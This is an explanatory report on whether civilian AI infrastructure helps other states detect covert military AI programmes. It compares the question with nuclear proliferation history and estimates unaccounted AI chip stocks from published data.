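# Detecting covert state military AI programmes through civilian AI infrastructure

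## What a covert military AI programme is and what counts as detecting it

A covert military AI programme is a state effort to develop or use artificial intelligence for military ends while hiding its existence, scale or purpose from other states. Any such programme now exists alongside a large and visible civilian industry. Companies buy AI chips by the million, build data centres that show up in satellite images, rent out computing time and employ engineers who publish papers and change jobs. The question is whether this civilian AI infrastructure (the chips, data centres, cloud services, staff and suppliers behind commercial and scientific AI) makes secret military work easier or harder for other states to detect.

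Private firms may expose a state's military AI work, because some information about their permits, suppliers, neighbours and lawsuits becomes public. In a lawsuit over AI data centres in Mississippi, the plaintiffs allege illegal operation and pollution. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department responded that national security requires the sites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, submitted a legal filing supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in a dispute over permits. He wrote that the military had used xAI's model Grok to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026).

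The opposite intuition is that the civilian AI industry provides cover for a military programme. Chips bought for chatbots can also train a targeting model, and one more data centre attracts little suspicion in a country that is building dozens. Analysts had much the same argument about whether civilian nuclear power could hide a secret bomb programme. Which intuition is right for AI depends on the kind of programme and what an observer wants to know about it.

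### Compute, chips and power

Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI models. Training is a long calculation that uses large amounts of data to set a model's internal numbers, called weights. Running a model, called inference, means using the finished weights for a task such as translating an intercepted message or labelling vehicles in drone video. The work in both is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. The time a training run takes is the number of FLOP it requires divided by the data centre's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

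*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful AI systems of 2024 used about 10²⁵ FLOP in training. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, reports that this amount had doubled roughly every six months for a decade. It also explains that outside observers watch compute because chips are physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy, and because a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

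Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training. The calculation below, for a training run at the 2024 frontier, makes the plausible assumption that the run achieves 40% of that speed in practice.

| H100-equivalents | Power, if the chips are H100s | Time for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP |
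|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10–0.13 MW | about 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.0–1.3 MW | 9 to 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | about a month |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | about 3 days |

The power column is based on two published estimates. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s.

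Newer chips need less power for the same work. Scher and Thiergart put the gain in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year, so after two years the work of the 130 MW site would need only about 50 MW. A working site in Virginia already does better than the H100 figure. *CoreWeave Chester VA*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre catalogue, lists 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW for the computers alone, or 0.93 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Power is therefore a rough guide to compute. If the age of the chips is unknown, a 10 MW load could mean 8,000 H100-equivalents or, with chips two years newer, 20,000.

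Users of compute do not have to own it. In cloud hosting, a provider owns and operates the machines, and customers send their work over a network, sometimes from another country.

### Four forms of covert programme

The most familiar example of a covert programme is one run in a separate, undeclared data centre, whose existence or AI use the state has not disclosed to whoever is monitoring it. The data centre needs its own chips, building, cooling and power supply, and outsiders may notice any of them.

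Diversion means using part of a known data centre's capacity for hidden military work while the operator declares the site, or sells its capacity, as civilian. It requires no new construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden sites and hidden use as separate problems. A verifier has to establish both that all use of known data centres is accounted for and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

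A state can also rent cloud capacity, at home or abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that renting in another jurisdiction can defeat checks based on where chips are or where they were shipped, because the chips never move. The cloud provider is then best placed to notice. A customer might split a large job into small ones to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice known as compute structuring. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this.

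The smallest programmes adapt models that civilians have already trained. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI procurement documents that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. The documents show the PLA acquiring US chips, as well as models trained on US compute or distilled from US models (trained on their outputs). These purchases were not covert, since the PLA published the tenders, but they show that a military can acquire models that civilians trained.

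Adapting a model can take very little compute. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, a hundredth of the 2024 frontier. On the assumptions in the table, 100 H100-equivalents can perform that much computation in a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits inside a 12-metre container. Much of the verification literature covers only much larger uses of compute. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so a verification system could work as they intend and still miss a project this small.

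These forms can overlap. Scher and Thiergart expect that advances in distributed training, which splits the training of one model across separate sites, will allow a large run to use several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Some of those clusters could be undeclared and others diverted or rented.

### Existence, scale and purpose

An observer may learn that a programme exists, how large it is, or what it is for. Evidence that establishes one of these often does not establish the others.

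Satellite images are good evidence that a data centre exists and fairly good evidence of its scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses them to date land clearing and roofing, identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units. The resulting power estimates have a wide margin of error. According to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish report on the project, Epoch AI has 80% confidence that the true value lies between 66% and 150% of its estimate, so a site that it puts at 100 MW might well draw 70 or 140. PurePC also quotes Epoch AI's researchers as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, or how much.

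The US Army's public plans for data centres show how little a building can reveal about its purpose. Private investors are to build and operate a three-gigawatt data centre at Fort Bliss in Texas and another large one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* reports that the Army will take its rent in computing capacity and that the developers may sell the surplus commercially. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army invited similar proposals for nine bases. Outsiders can learn where the Fort Bliss data centre is and roughly how much electricity it will need, but they cannot see how its work is divided between soldiers and paying customers. One per cent of three gigawatts is 30 MW, enough for more than 20,000 H100s, so even a small error in estimating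 that division could conceal a substantial programme.

Documents, by contrast, can show what a programme is for but not how large it is. Stanley's account of Grok makes clear what the model was for, but not how much compute the targeting took. A tender for a military language model may likewise establish that a programme exists and what its purpose is, but not its size.

### Missed programmes, false alarms and warning time

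An observer can fail to notice a real programme, which is a missed detection, or mistake an innocent site for a covert one, which is a false alarm. An observer who acts on weaker evidence to reduce missed detections will get more false alarms.

The more innocent sites a detection method has to check, the more false alarms it produces. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw heavy, steady power, and the United States alone has 137 identified mining sites. Suppose, for illustration, that a method flags 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If it is applied to 1,000 sites, one of them covert, it will probably flag the covert site along with about 50 innocent ones. Any single flagged site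 then has less than a one in fifty chance of being covert. Each new civilian data centre adds another innocent site to check, so a civilian boom provides cover for a covert programme even when every building is visible.

How much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. In 1963, seismology could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections to police a test ban. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* draws a parallel with AI and describes both numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty.

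The standard of proof also changes what a detection estimate means. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a US–China agreement that Washington carries out competently. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its result that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The group stresses that such figures are uncertain, and its members disagreed among themselves. Unambiguous evidence is also a high standard. American analysts might have strong suspicions long before they had proof, and a government might act on those suspicions.

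Detection must also come in time. Warning time is the time between detecting a programme and its reaching a militarily important result. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early", before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", with detection very likely. Spotting construction helps make warning early. PurePC reports that xAI planned to have Colossus 2, its giant data centre in Memphis, fully running twelve months after building began. An observer who spotted ground being cleared for a covert site built at that pace would have about a year's warning, plus the time training took.

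Diversion gives inspectors no such extra time, because the chips are already installed and running. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the run in the table takes a month, so inspectors who visit once a quarter could arrive after it has finished.

### Three families of verification method

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for verifying AI agreements and sort them by the cooperation they need.

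National technical means require little or no access from the suspected state. In arms control, the phrase refers to a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. Wasil and colleagues use it more broadly, to cover five methods: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They judge that these methods can plausibly reveal large AI infrastructure and unusual patterns in power use, imports or payments, but have limited ability to identify violations in software. The methods are therefore better at showing that a programme exists and how large it is than at showing its purpose, although a well-placed whistleblower could reveal all three.

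Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors could check chips against a declared inventory, read activity logs and interview staff, and so get much closer to establishing a programme's purpose. They can do this only if the suspected state lets them in.

Hardware-dependent methods build monitoring into the chip, which would report its location or signal when someone uses it outside agreed limits. Chip makers would have to adopt the design, and chips already in circulation lack it. Scher and Thiergart think location reporting probably needs better protection against tampering, while physical inspections could start immediately if states granted access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates for hardware verification in general that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

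All ten methods are for detecting unauthorised data centres or unauthorised training. Wasil and colleagues leave the detection of unauthorised deployment, including military uses of a finished model, to future work. That omission matters a great deal here, because an army can run a civilian model without training anything.

The United States and China have no agreement that would provide the access or the chip designs. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). For now, each has to look for the other's hidden military AI using its own satellites, informants and trade records, and whatever the other's civilian industry makes public.

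## What civilian nuclear power revealed about secret weapons programmes

Decades of real cases bear on the dispute over civilian nuclear power. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Plutonium forms inside power reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. A country with nuclear power therefore has some of the equipment, material and trained people that a weapons programme needs.

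In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Miller (2017) argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier for other states to detect and punish. Miller argues that the usual view for most of the nuclear age, that power stations would help to spread the bomb, therefore exaggerates the danger.

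Miller describes three ways a civilian nuclear programme can help expose a secret weapons programme. A country with power reactors regularly buys material and technology from foreign firms, and intelligence agencies can watch those purchases or use them to infiltrate the programme. Its reactors, research centres and nuclear scientists give the agencies known targets. Most energy programmes are also under safeguards, the inspections and accounting checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect military use of civilian plants and material. Countries accept safeguards as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or because their suppliers demand them. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller's shorter version for policymakers, adds that a government planning reactors in a tense region, or without a convincing economic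 reason, invites suspicion from the start.

Governments created much of this scrutiny on purpose. The United States and other suppliers attached conditions to nuclear sales because they feared that reactors would spread the bomb, and Miller suggests that acting on this fear helped keep it from coming true. If so, a civilian industry exposes secret work mainly when other states have arranged to monitor the industry.

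### Sixty American intelligence assessments

Miller tested the argument on declassified US assessments of foreign weapons programmes. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already coded each assessment by whether it underestimated, overestimated or correctly judged a programme's current or future progress. Miller kept 60 assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons, and compared countries that had a power reactor running or under construction with countries that had neither. The counts below are calculated from Miller's percentages.

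| US assessment of the weapons programme | Country with an energy programme | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated its progress | 4 (14.8%) | 17 (51.5%) |
| Overestimated its progress | 13 (48.1%) | 5 (15.2%) |
| Judged it correctly | 10 (37%) | 11 (33%) |
| Total | 27 | 33 |

American analysts were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme in a country that had a nuclear energy programme. The difference remains statistically significant when Miller controls for the year and for whether the country was an ally or an adversary of the United States. But the analysts were hardly more likely to be right, because a rise in overestimates offset most of the drop in underestimates. Analysts could have produced much the same pattern by guessing high whenever a country had reactors, without learning anything from purchases, sites or inspectors.

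Miller also tried narrower definitions of an energy programme that counted only operating reactors. Under these definitions, overestimates and underestimates both became less common, which suggests that watching an established industry does improve accuracy and that a reactor under construction mostly causes alarm. But the drop in underestimates was no longer statistically significant.

The data have other weaknesses. Governments do not release documents at random, and Miller warns that the United States may have withheld some of its underestimates. The 60 assessments cover only 15 countries, and they are not independent if the same agencies carried their mistakes about a country from one report to the next. The sample can also include only weapons programmes that eventually came to light. Since every assessment concerns a real weapons programme, the sample cannot show how often analysts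 suspected an innocent country. Miller counts 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued the bomb.

Countries with nuclear energy programmes also came under more pressure. Miller examined the years between 1945 and 2000 in which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons. Countries with an energy programme faced US sanctions over their weapons work in 29% of those years, compared with 8.9% for countries without one. Miller reads this as a sign that timely detection led to pressure. It may also reflect leverage, because reactors gave the United States something to withhold. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials present favoured accepting American demands, since nuclear plants would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

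### Iraq, North Korea, Israel and South Africa

American analysts missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme partly because they expected it to follow the civilian route. After Israel bombed the Osirak research reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no weapons programme. It judged that Iraq's chances of a weapons capability by the 1990s depended critically on getting a sizeable foreign reactor fairly soon, preferably a power reactor, but enrichment required no reactor. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon.

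Bunn's (2001) country-by-country history, *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs*, records that Iraq hid large undeclared plants from IAEA inspectors and concealed secret work at sites it had declared. It used Iraqi nationals at the agency to learn how inspections worked. Governments later tightened safeguards and export controls, so these methods would be harder to repeat, but they worked for about a decade while Iraq was under inspection.

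North Korea began building a reactor in 1980. American intelligence agencies noticed the site in 1982, realised in 1984 that the reactor was a larger type better suited to making plutonium, and became convinced only in 1989 that North Korea was pursuing weapons. By 1992, IAEA analysis indicated that the country had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea had no working nuclear power industry. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed that its reactors were not connected to power lines, which made it hard to believe that they were meant to generate electricity.

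Israel had no nuclear energy programme either. It began building a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s. US intelligence took a few years to learn of the weapons programme and then tended to underestimate it through the 1960s. According to Bunn, France supplied the plants ostensibly for civilian purposes but did not require safeguards, and Israel hid the weapons work from American visitors who came to confirm that Dimona was peaceful. Because Israel had no civilian nuclear industry around Dimona, outsiders had little to check the official story against.

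South Africa fits Miller's argument badly. It announced an enrichment plant, justified it as part of its nuclear energy programme and then used it to make highly enriched uranium for bombs. Even so, American analysts mostly underestimated the weapons programme. Sanctions had little effect on the programme because South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if the country gave up its weapons.

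Argentina had a working power reactor, bought from West Germany, from 1974, and began work on a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978. Only about a dozen people knew of the entire project. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a 2021 comparison of American, British and West German intelligence, found no mention of the plant in US or British assessments before Argentina announced it in 1983. According to a 1985 CIA report, the United States had known of the site since 1981, but it may have known of the building without understanding its purpose. A former Argentine official recalled that an American attaché had asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that his hosts had camouflaged everything. Many scholars doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb, so Pilcaniyeu may not count as a missed weapons programme. But Argentina was able to disguise a sensitive plant despite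 having a civilian nuclear industry, foreign suppliers and a reactor in operation.

### Means and political cover

Evidence also supports the older view. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found that states with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons, and that this held for nuclear energy agreements in particular. Miller objects that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. A cooperation agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a country has an energy programme.

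Miller's own figures do not rule out Fuhrmann's concern. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, against 0.20% for other countries. Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and better able to build bombs. After Miller adjusts for this, the estimated odds of starting a weapons programme are 40% higher for countries with energy programmes. That difference is not statistically significant, but so few countries have started weapons programmes that the data could hardly have detected a moderate effect. Among countries that pursued a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one.

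A civilian programme can help both the people building a bomb and the people looking for it. Brazil's military ran a secret "parallel programme" staffed partly by people who had trained in an inspected civilian programme with Germany. Iran used its civilian programme extensively as cover for purchases intended for weapons work. Taiwan put an ostensibly civilian research institute next to a secret military site, with one security system for both. But, as Bunn recounts, IAEA and US inspections in the 1970s found strong evidence that Taiwan planned to divert material from its safeguarded facilities, and the United States forced it to dismantle its reprocessing plants.

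In most of these cases, the civilian programme concealed the purpose of a purchase or a building more than its existence. The physicist John Holdren described nuclear power as a "legitimating cover" for activities that would otherwise look unmistakably military. The NPT strengthens that cover by guaranteeing its members the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which they have used to justify enrichment. Carlson argues in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* that earlier weapons efforts by NPT members were secret programmes with little or no direct link to their inspected civilian ones. Iran changed this by claiming a right to enrich under inspection. A state in that position could build up its capacity openly and switch to weapons later.

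According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), a centrifuge plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make material for dozens of bombs a year. The operator could start making weapons material within days by feeding the plant's low-enriched uranium back through the machines, so even inspectors who knew everything about the plant might give almost no warning.

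### Small centrifuge plants

A state that wants to avoid attention may do better without nuclear power. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could build basic gas centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled parts. These machines spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study, Kemp bases this conclusion on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and says the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. Miller accepts the point and cites Kemp's finding that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

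Enrichment used to be very hard to hide. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces a uranium gas through porous barriers. The plant employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), compares it with a small centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

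Wood and colleagues explain why remote sensing struggles to find a centrifuge plant. The plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a restaurant kitchen, so an infrared camera cannot pick it out. A gaseous diffusion plant uses 10,000. Most of a centrifuge plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leak very little gas, and nobody can detect the leaks from more than a few kilometres away. An agency therefore needs to know roughly where the plant is before it can confirm what it is. Iran kept its centrifuge work secret for more than 15 years, until sources outside government revealed it in 2002. In 2008, Wood and colleagues could cite no evidence of an enrichment plant in North Korea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea* (2010) later discussed a report, linked to the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, of a pilot plant there with 2,000 centrifuges.

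AI projects, like enrichment plants, can be large or small. Training a frontier model takes a large building and a lot of power, as enriching uranium at Oak Ridge did. Adapting an existing model takes only a hundred or so chips, which a diesel generator could power. Miller's findings concern countries with large industrial sites, so they are a better guide to frontier training than to adapting existing models.

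### Research since 2017

Later studies give Miller's argument about detection only limited support. Miller's own *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 US assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of those that could be tested proved correct. Accuracy improved sharply around 1960, which Miller attributes to intelligence agencies learning from early failures.

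If civilian nuclear power made countries' intentions easier to read, it should also have made assessments more accurate. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* estimates that assessments were 9.5 percentage points more likely to be correct when the country had an energy programme, but the evidence is weak. When Miller adjusts for fixed differences between countries, the estimate is about the same but no longer statistically significant. Energy programmes also had no clear effect on how often analysts failed to predict that a country would go nuclear. Accuracy improved by roughly 40 percentage points after 1958, about four times the estimate for energy programmes.

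The United States introduced its Corona spy satellites in 1959, but the appendix notes that their photographs of India's nuclear sites were of little use in judging whether India would build a bomb. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* similarly concludes, from assessments of India and Argentina, that more information about intentions did not in itself make them more accurate. West German intelligence had detailed technical knowledge and human sources on India, yet its reports contained little analysis. The same study found that the intelligence agencies of the three assessing countries did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race. That exception matters for AI because American and Chinese analysts would be judging each other's programmes during a race.

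These studies do not overturn Miller's 2017 comparison, because they deal largely with intentions and it measured progress. Miller's claim about sanctions has been better received. In a set of reviews published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Julia MacDonald found Miller's later book convincing on the role of US sanctions in limiting proliferation.

### Purchases, sites and safeguards in AI

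Of Miller's three channels, foreign purchases and visible sites and staff already exist for AI. Safeguards do not.

| Channel | Nuclear power | AI today | A state that makes its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign purchases | Reactors, equipment and regular fuel supplies | Available where a state imports chips | Fails for finished chips |
| Sites and staff | Reactors, research centres and nuclear scientists | Available, but there are many similar data centres | Still available |
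| Safeguards | IAEA inspections, required by treaty or by suppliers | None | Would need the state's own consent |

Chip purchases are a promising source of evidence on importers, because few companies make advanced chips. The nuclear market is concentrated too. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor. But a reactor's owner has to keep dealing with suppliers because it needs new fuel regularly, while a chip can run for years without another purchase. Some proposals would therefore track chips after their sale.

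Chip sales reveal much less about a state that makes its own chips. China already produces some of its AI chips. Its imports of chip-making equipment can help outsiders estimate how many it could produce, but they don't show which building the chips go to or what they are used for there. Chip sales also don't show when a state rents compute abroad.

Sites and staff can be observed without an agreement, even in a state that makes its own chips, but military sites are hard to tell from civilian ones. An enrichment or reprocessing plant is suspicious in itself, because a small nuclear energy programme can rarely justify the cost of one. In the 1970s the United States fully or partly succeeded in blocking exports of such plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in tightening the safeguards on them. Military AI has no stage that is suspicious in the same way. A data centre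 needs a power line whether its work is military or civilian, so the detail that undermined North Korea's story would not help distinguish the two.

AI lacks safeguards most of all, and the nuclear record suggests two ways to get them: a treaty that allows inspectors into declared data centres, or export rules that make inspection a condition of sale. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. Chip-exporting states could attach similar terms to large sales. This would cover importers without needing a global treaty, but a state with its own chip industry could refuse the terms.

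An inspection that found military AI work would prove less than one that found nuclear weapons work. Most NPT members have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so evidence of weapons work is evidence of a violation. States have made no comparable promise about military AI, and many run such programmes openly. An inspector who found soldiers using a commercial data centre would still have to show that the work was secret, or larger than the state had admitted.

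Miller's evidence also comes mainly from US monitoring of weaker countries, several of which relied on the United States for fuel or protection. The Soviet Union and China are the great-power rivals in the data, and both built their first bombs without a nuclear energy programme. The nuclear record therefore contains no case in which a rival great power's civilian industry revealed a secret weapons programme, which is what American and Chinese analysts would hope for with AI.

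## Tracking AI chips from factory to owner

A state that wants its own hidden data centre first has to get the chips, and only a few companies can make them. Analysts can therefore put a limit on hidden compute without knowing where to look for it. They estimate how many chips factories have produced, then subtract the chips that have gone out of use and the chips they can locate. The remainder is the most that anyone could be hiding:

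chips produced − chips retired − chips located = most that could be hidden

Ordinary companies that analysts have not traced will usually own most of the remainder. The limit also depends on the production figure, because analysts cannot identify a chip as missing if they never counted it.

### From the factory to the data centre

Chip makers print the circuits of an advanced AI processor onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten list three HBM producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC fabricates almost all of the processors and also dominates advanced packaging, the stage that joins processor and memory into one unit. AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 fabrication plants by Scher and Thiergart's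 count, few enough for inspectors to cover them all.

Analysts can also compare chip counts from different stages of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much advanced silicon, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. If packaging plants had used enough memory for far more chips than the designers reported selling, the sales figures would probably omit some chips.

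The production figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* come mainly from company earnings reports, analysts' estimates and the press. The civilian industry makes compute more visible because Nvidia publishes its revenue for shareholders, and foreign analysts can use the same figures to estimate the most compute a state could be hiding.

Chips are harder to follow after packaging. Designers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server maker, weeks or months before the chips start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The other 4 to 8 million were in server factories, warehouses and unfinished data centres, where a survey of working sites would miss them.

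### Twenty million H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten's study, published in July 2026, uses Epoch AI's data to draw up a rough balance for the world.

| | Million H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a particular owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
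| In data centres that Epoch AI had located | about 3.0 | 15% |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but the figure matches Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. The difference matters because inspectors count physical chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with US export rules, counts as only 0.15, according to Epoch AI's sales data. A million H100-equivalents could therefore be about 430,000 TPUv7s or nearly 7 million H20s.

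The first three rows below the total leave 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. Investigators have not yet done that work, so this is a judgement about what they could find.

Even the world total is too imprecise to support a firm limit of one million. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it handled Oracle's chips, which had inflated both the "other" category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. Its estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Some of those errors cancel when analysts add the chips together, but a 5% error in the total is still a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also covers only the five largest designers of dedicated AI chips, so it misses some production.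 It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference because so much of the stock is new.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies that the industry added about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, and reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold in 2026, the world total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and a 5% gap would be more than 2.5 million.

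Analysts have also located more of the stock. Epoch AI's catalogue now covers 96 data centres with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of power for their computers. If these sites get as much computing from each megawatt as the largest ones in the catalogue, they hold between 12 and 19 million H100-equivalents. That would be roughly a quarter to a third of the projected stock, up from 15%.

### What a million missing H100-equivalents could run

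A million H100-equivalents would draw 1.3 GW at 1.3 kW each. Newer equipment gives a similar figure. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing power, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and its computers use 946 MW. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20–50%, for a total of about 1.1 to 1.4 GW.

If a million really is the limit, nobody is hiding a data centre much larger than Colossus 2, and no state could be secretly running as much compute as OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. But that million could be spread over many smaller sites. The last column shows how many sites there could be if investigators traced none of the 4.5 million.

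| H100-equivalents at each site | Power at each site | Sites if 1 million are missing | Sites if 4.5 million are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 GW | 1 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 10 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 100 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1,000 | 4,500 |

A site in the third row, big enough to train a 2024 frontier model, holds only 0.05% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. To rule out such a site by counting alone, analysts would need production and location figures accurate to within 0.05%, and no public estimate is nearly that accurate. Counting chips is therefore much more useful for bounding the total size of covert programmes than their number. Satellite searches can help only with the larger sites.

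The global remainder also overstates what most individual states could have. According to an analysis of customs and production data reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China and the remaining 18% to all other countries. Import records could set quite a low limit on the number of chips held by a country that imports a few thousand a year and makes none, but they set practically no limit for the United States.

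### Owner, location and use

The estimate of a million missing H100-equivalents excludes every chip whose owner investigators could trace, even if the chip's location is unknown. Subtracting only the 3.0 million located chips from the total of 20.2 million leaves 17.2 million, enough to draw 22 GW. Using the lower figure means assuming that known owners are not doing hidden military work.

Whether an analyst can reasonably exclude chips owned by large American technology companies depends on which state the analyst suspects. Google is unlikely to be hosting a secret Chinese weapons programme on its chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, and a Chinese analyst looking for hidden American programmes could not simply exclude all of it.

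Knowing who owns a chip does not establish which country it is in. Epoch AI assigns computing power to companies, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's "China" category covers companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese government, and excludes the computing power that Chinese firms rent overseas.

Knowing who owns a chip reveals even less about how it is used. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, and Epoch AI lists that compute under the cloud companies that own it. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The chips switched entirely to Anthropic's work while xAI still owned them.

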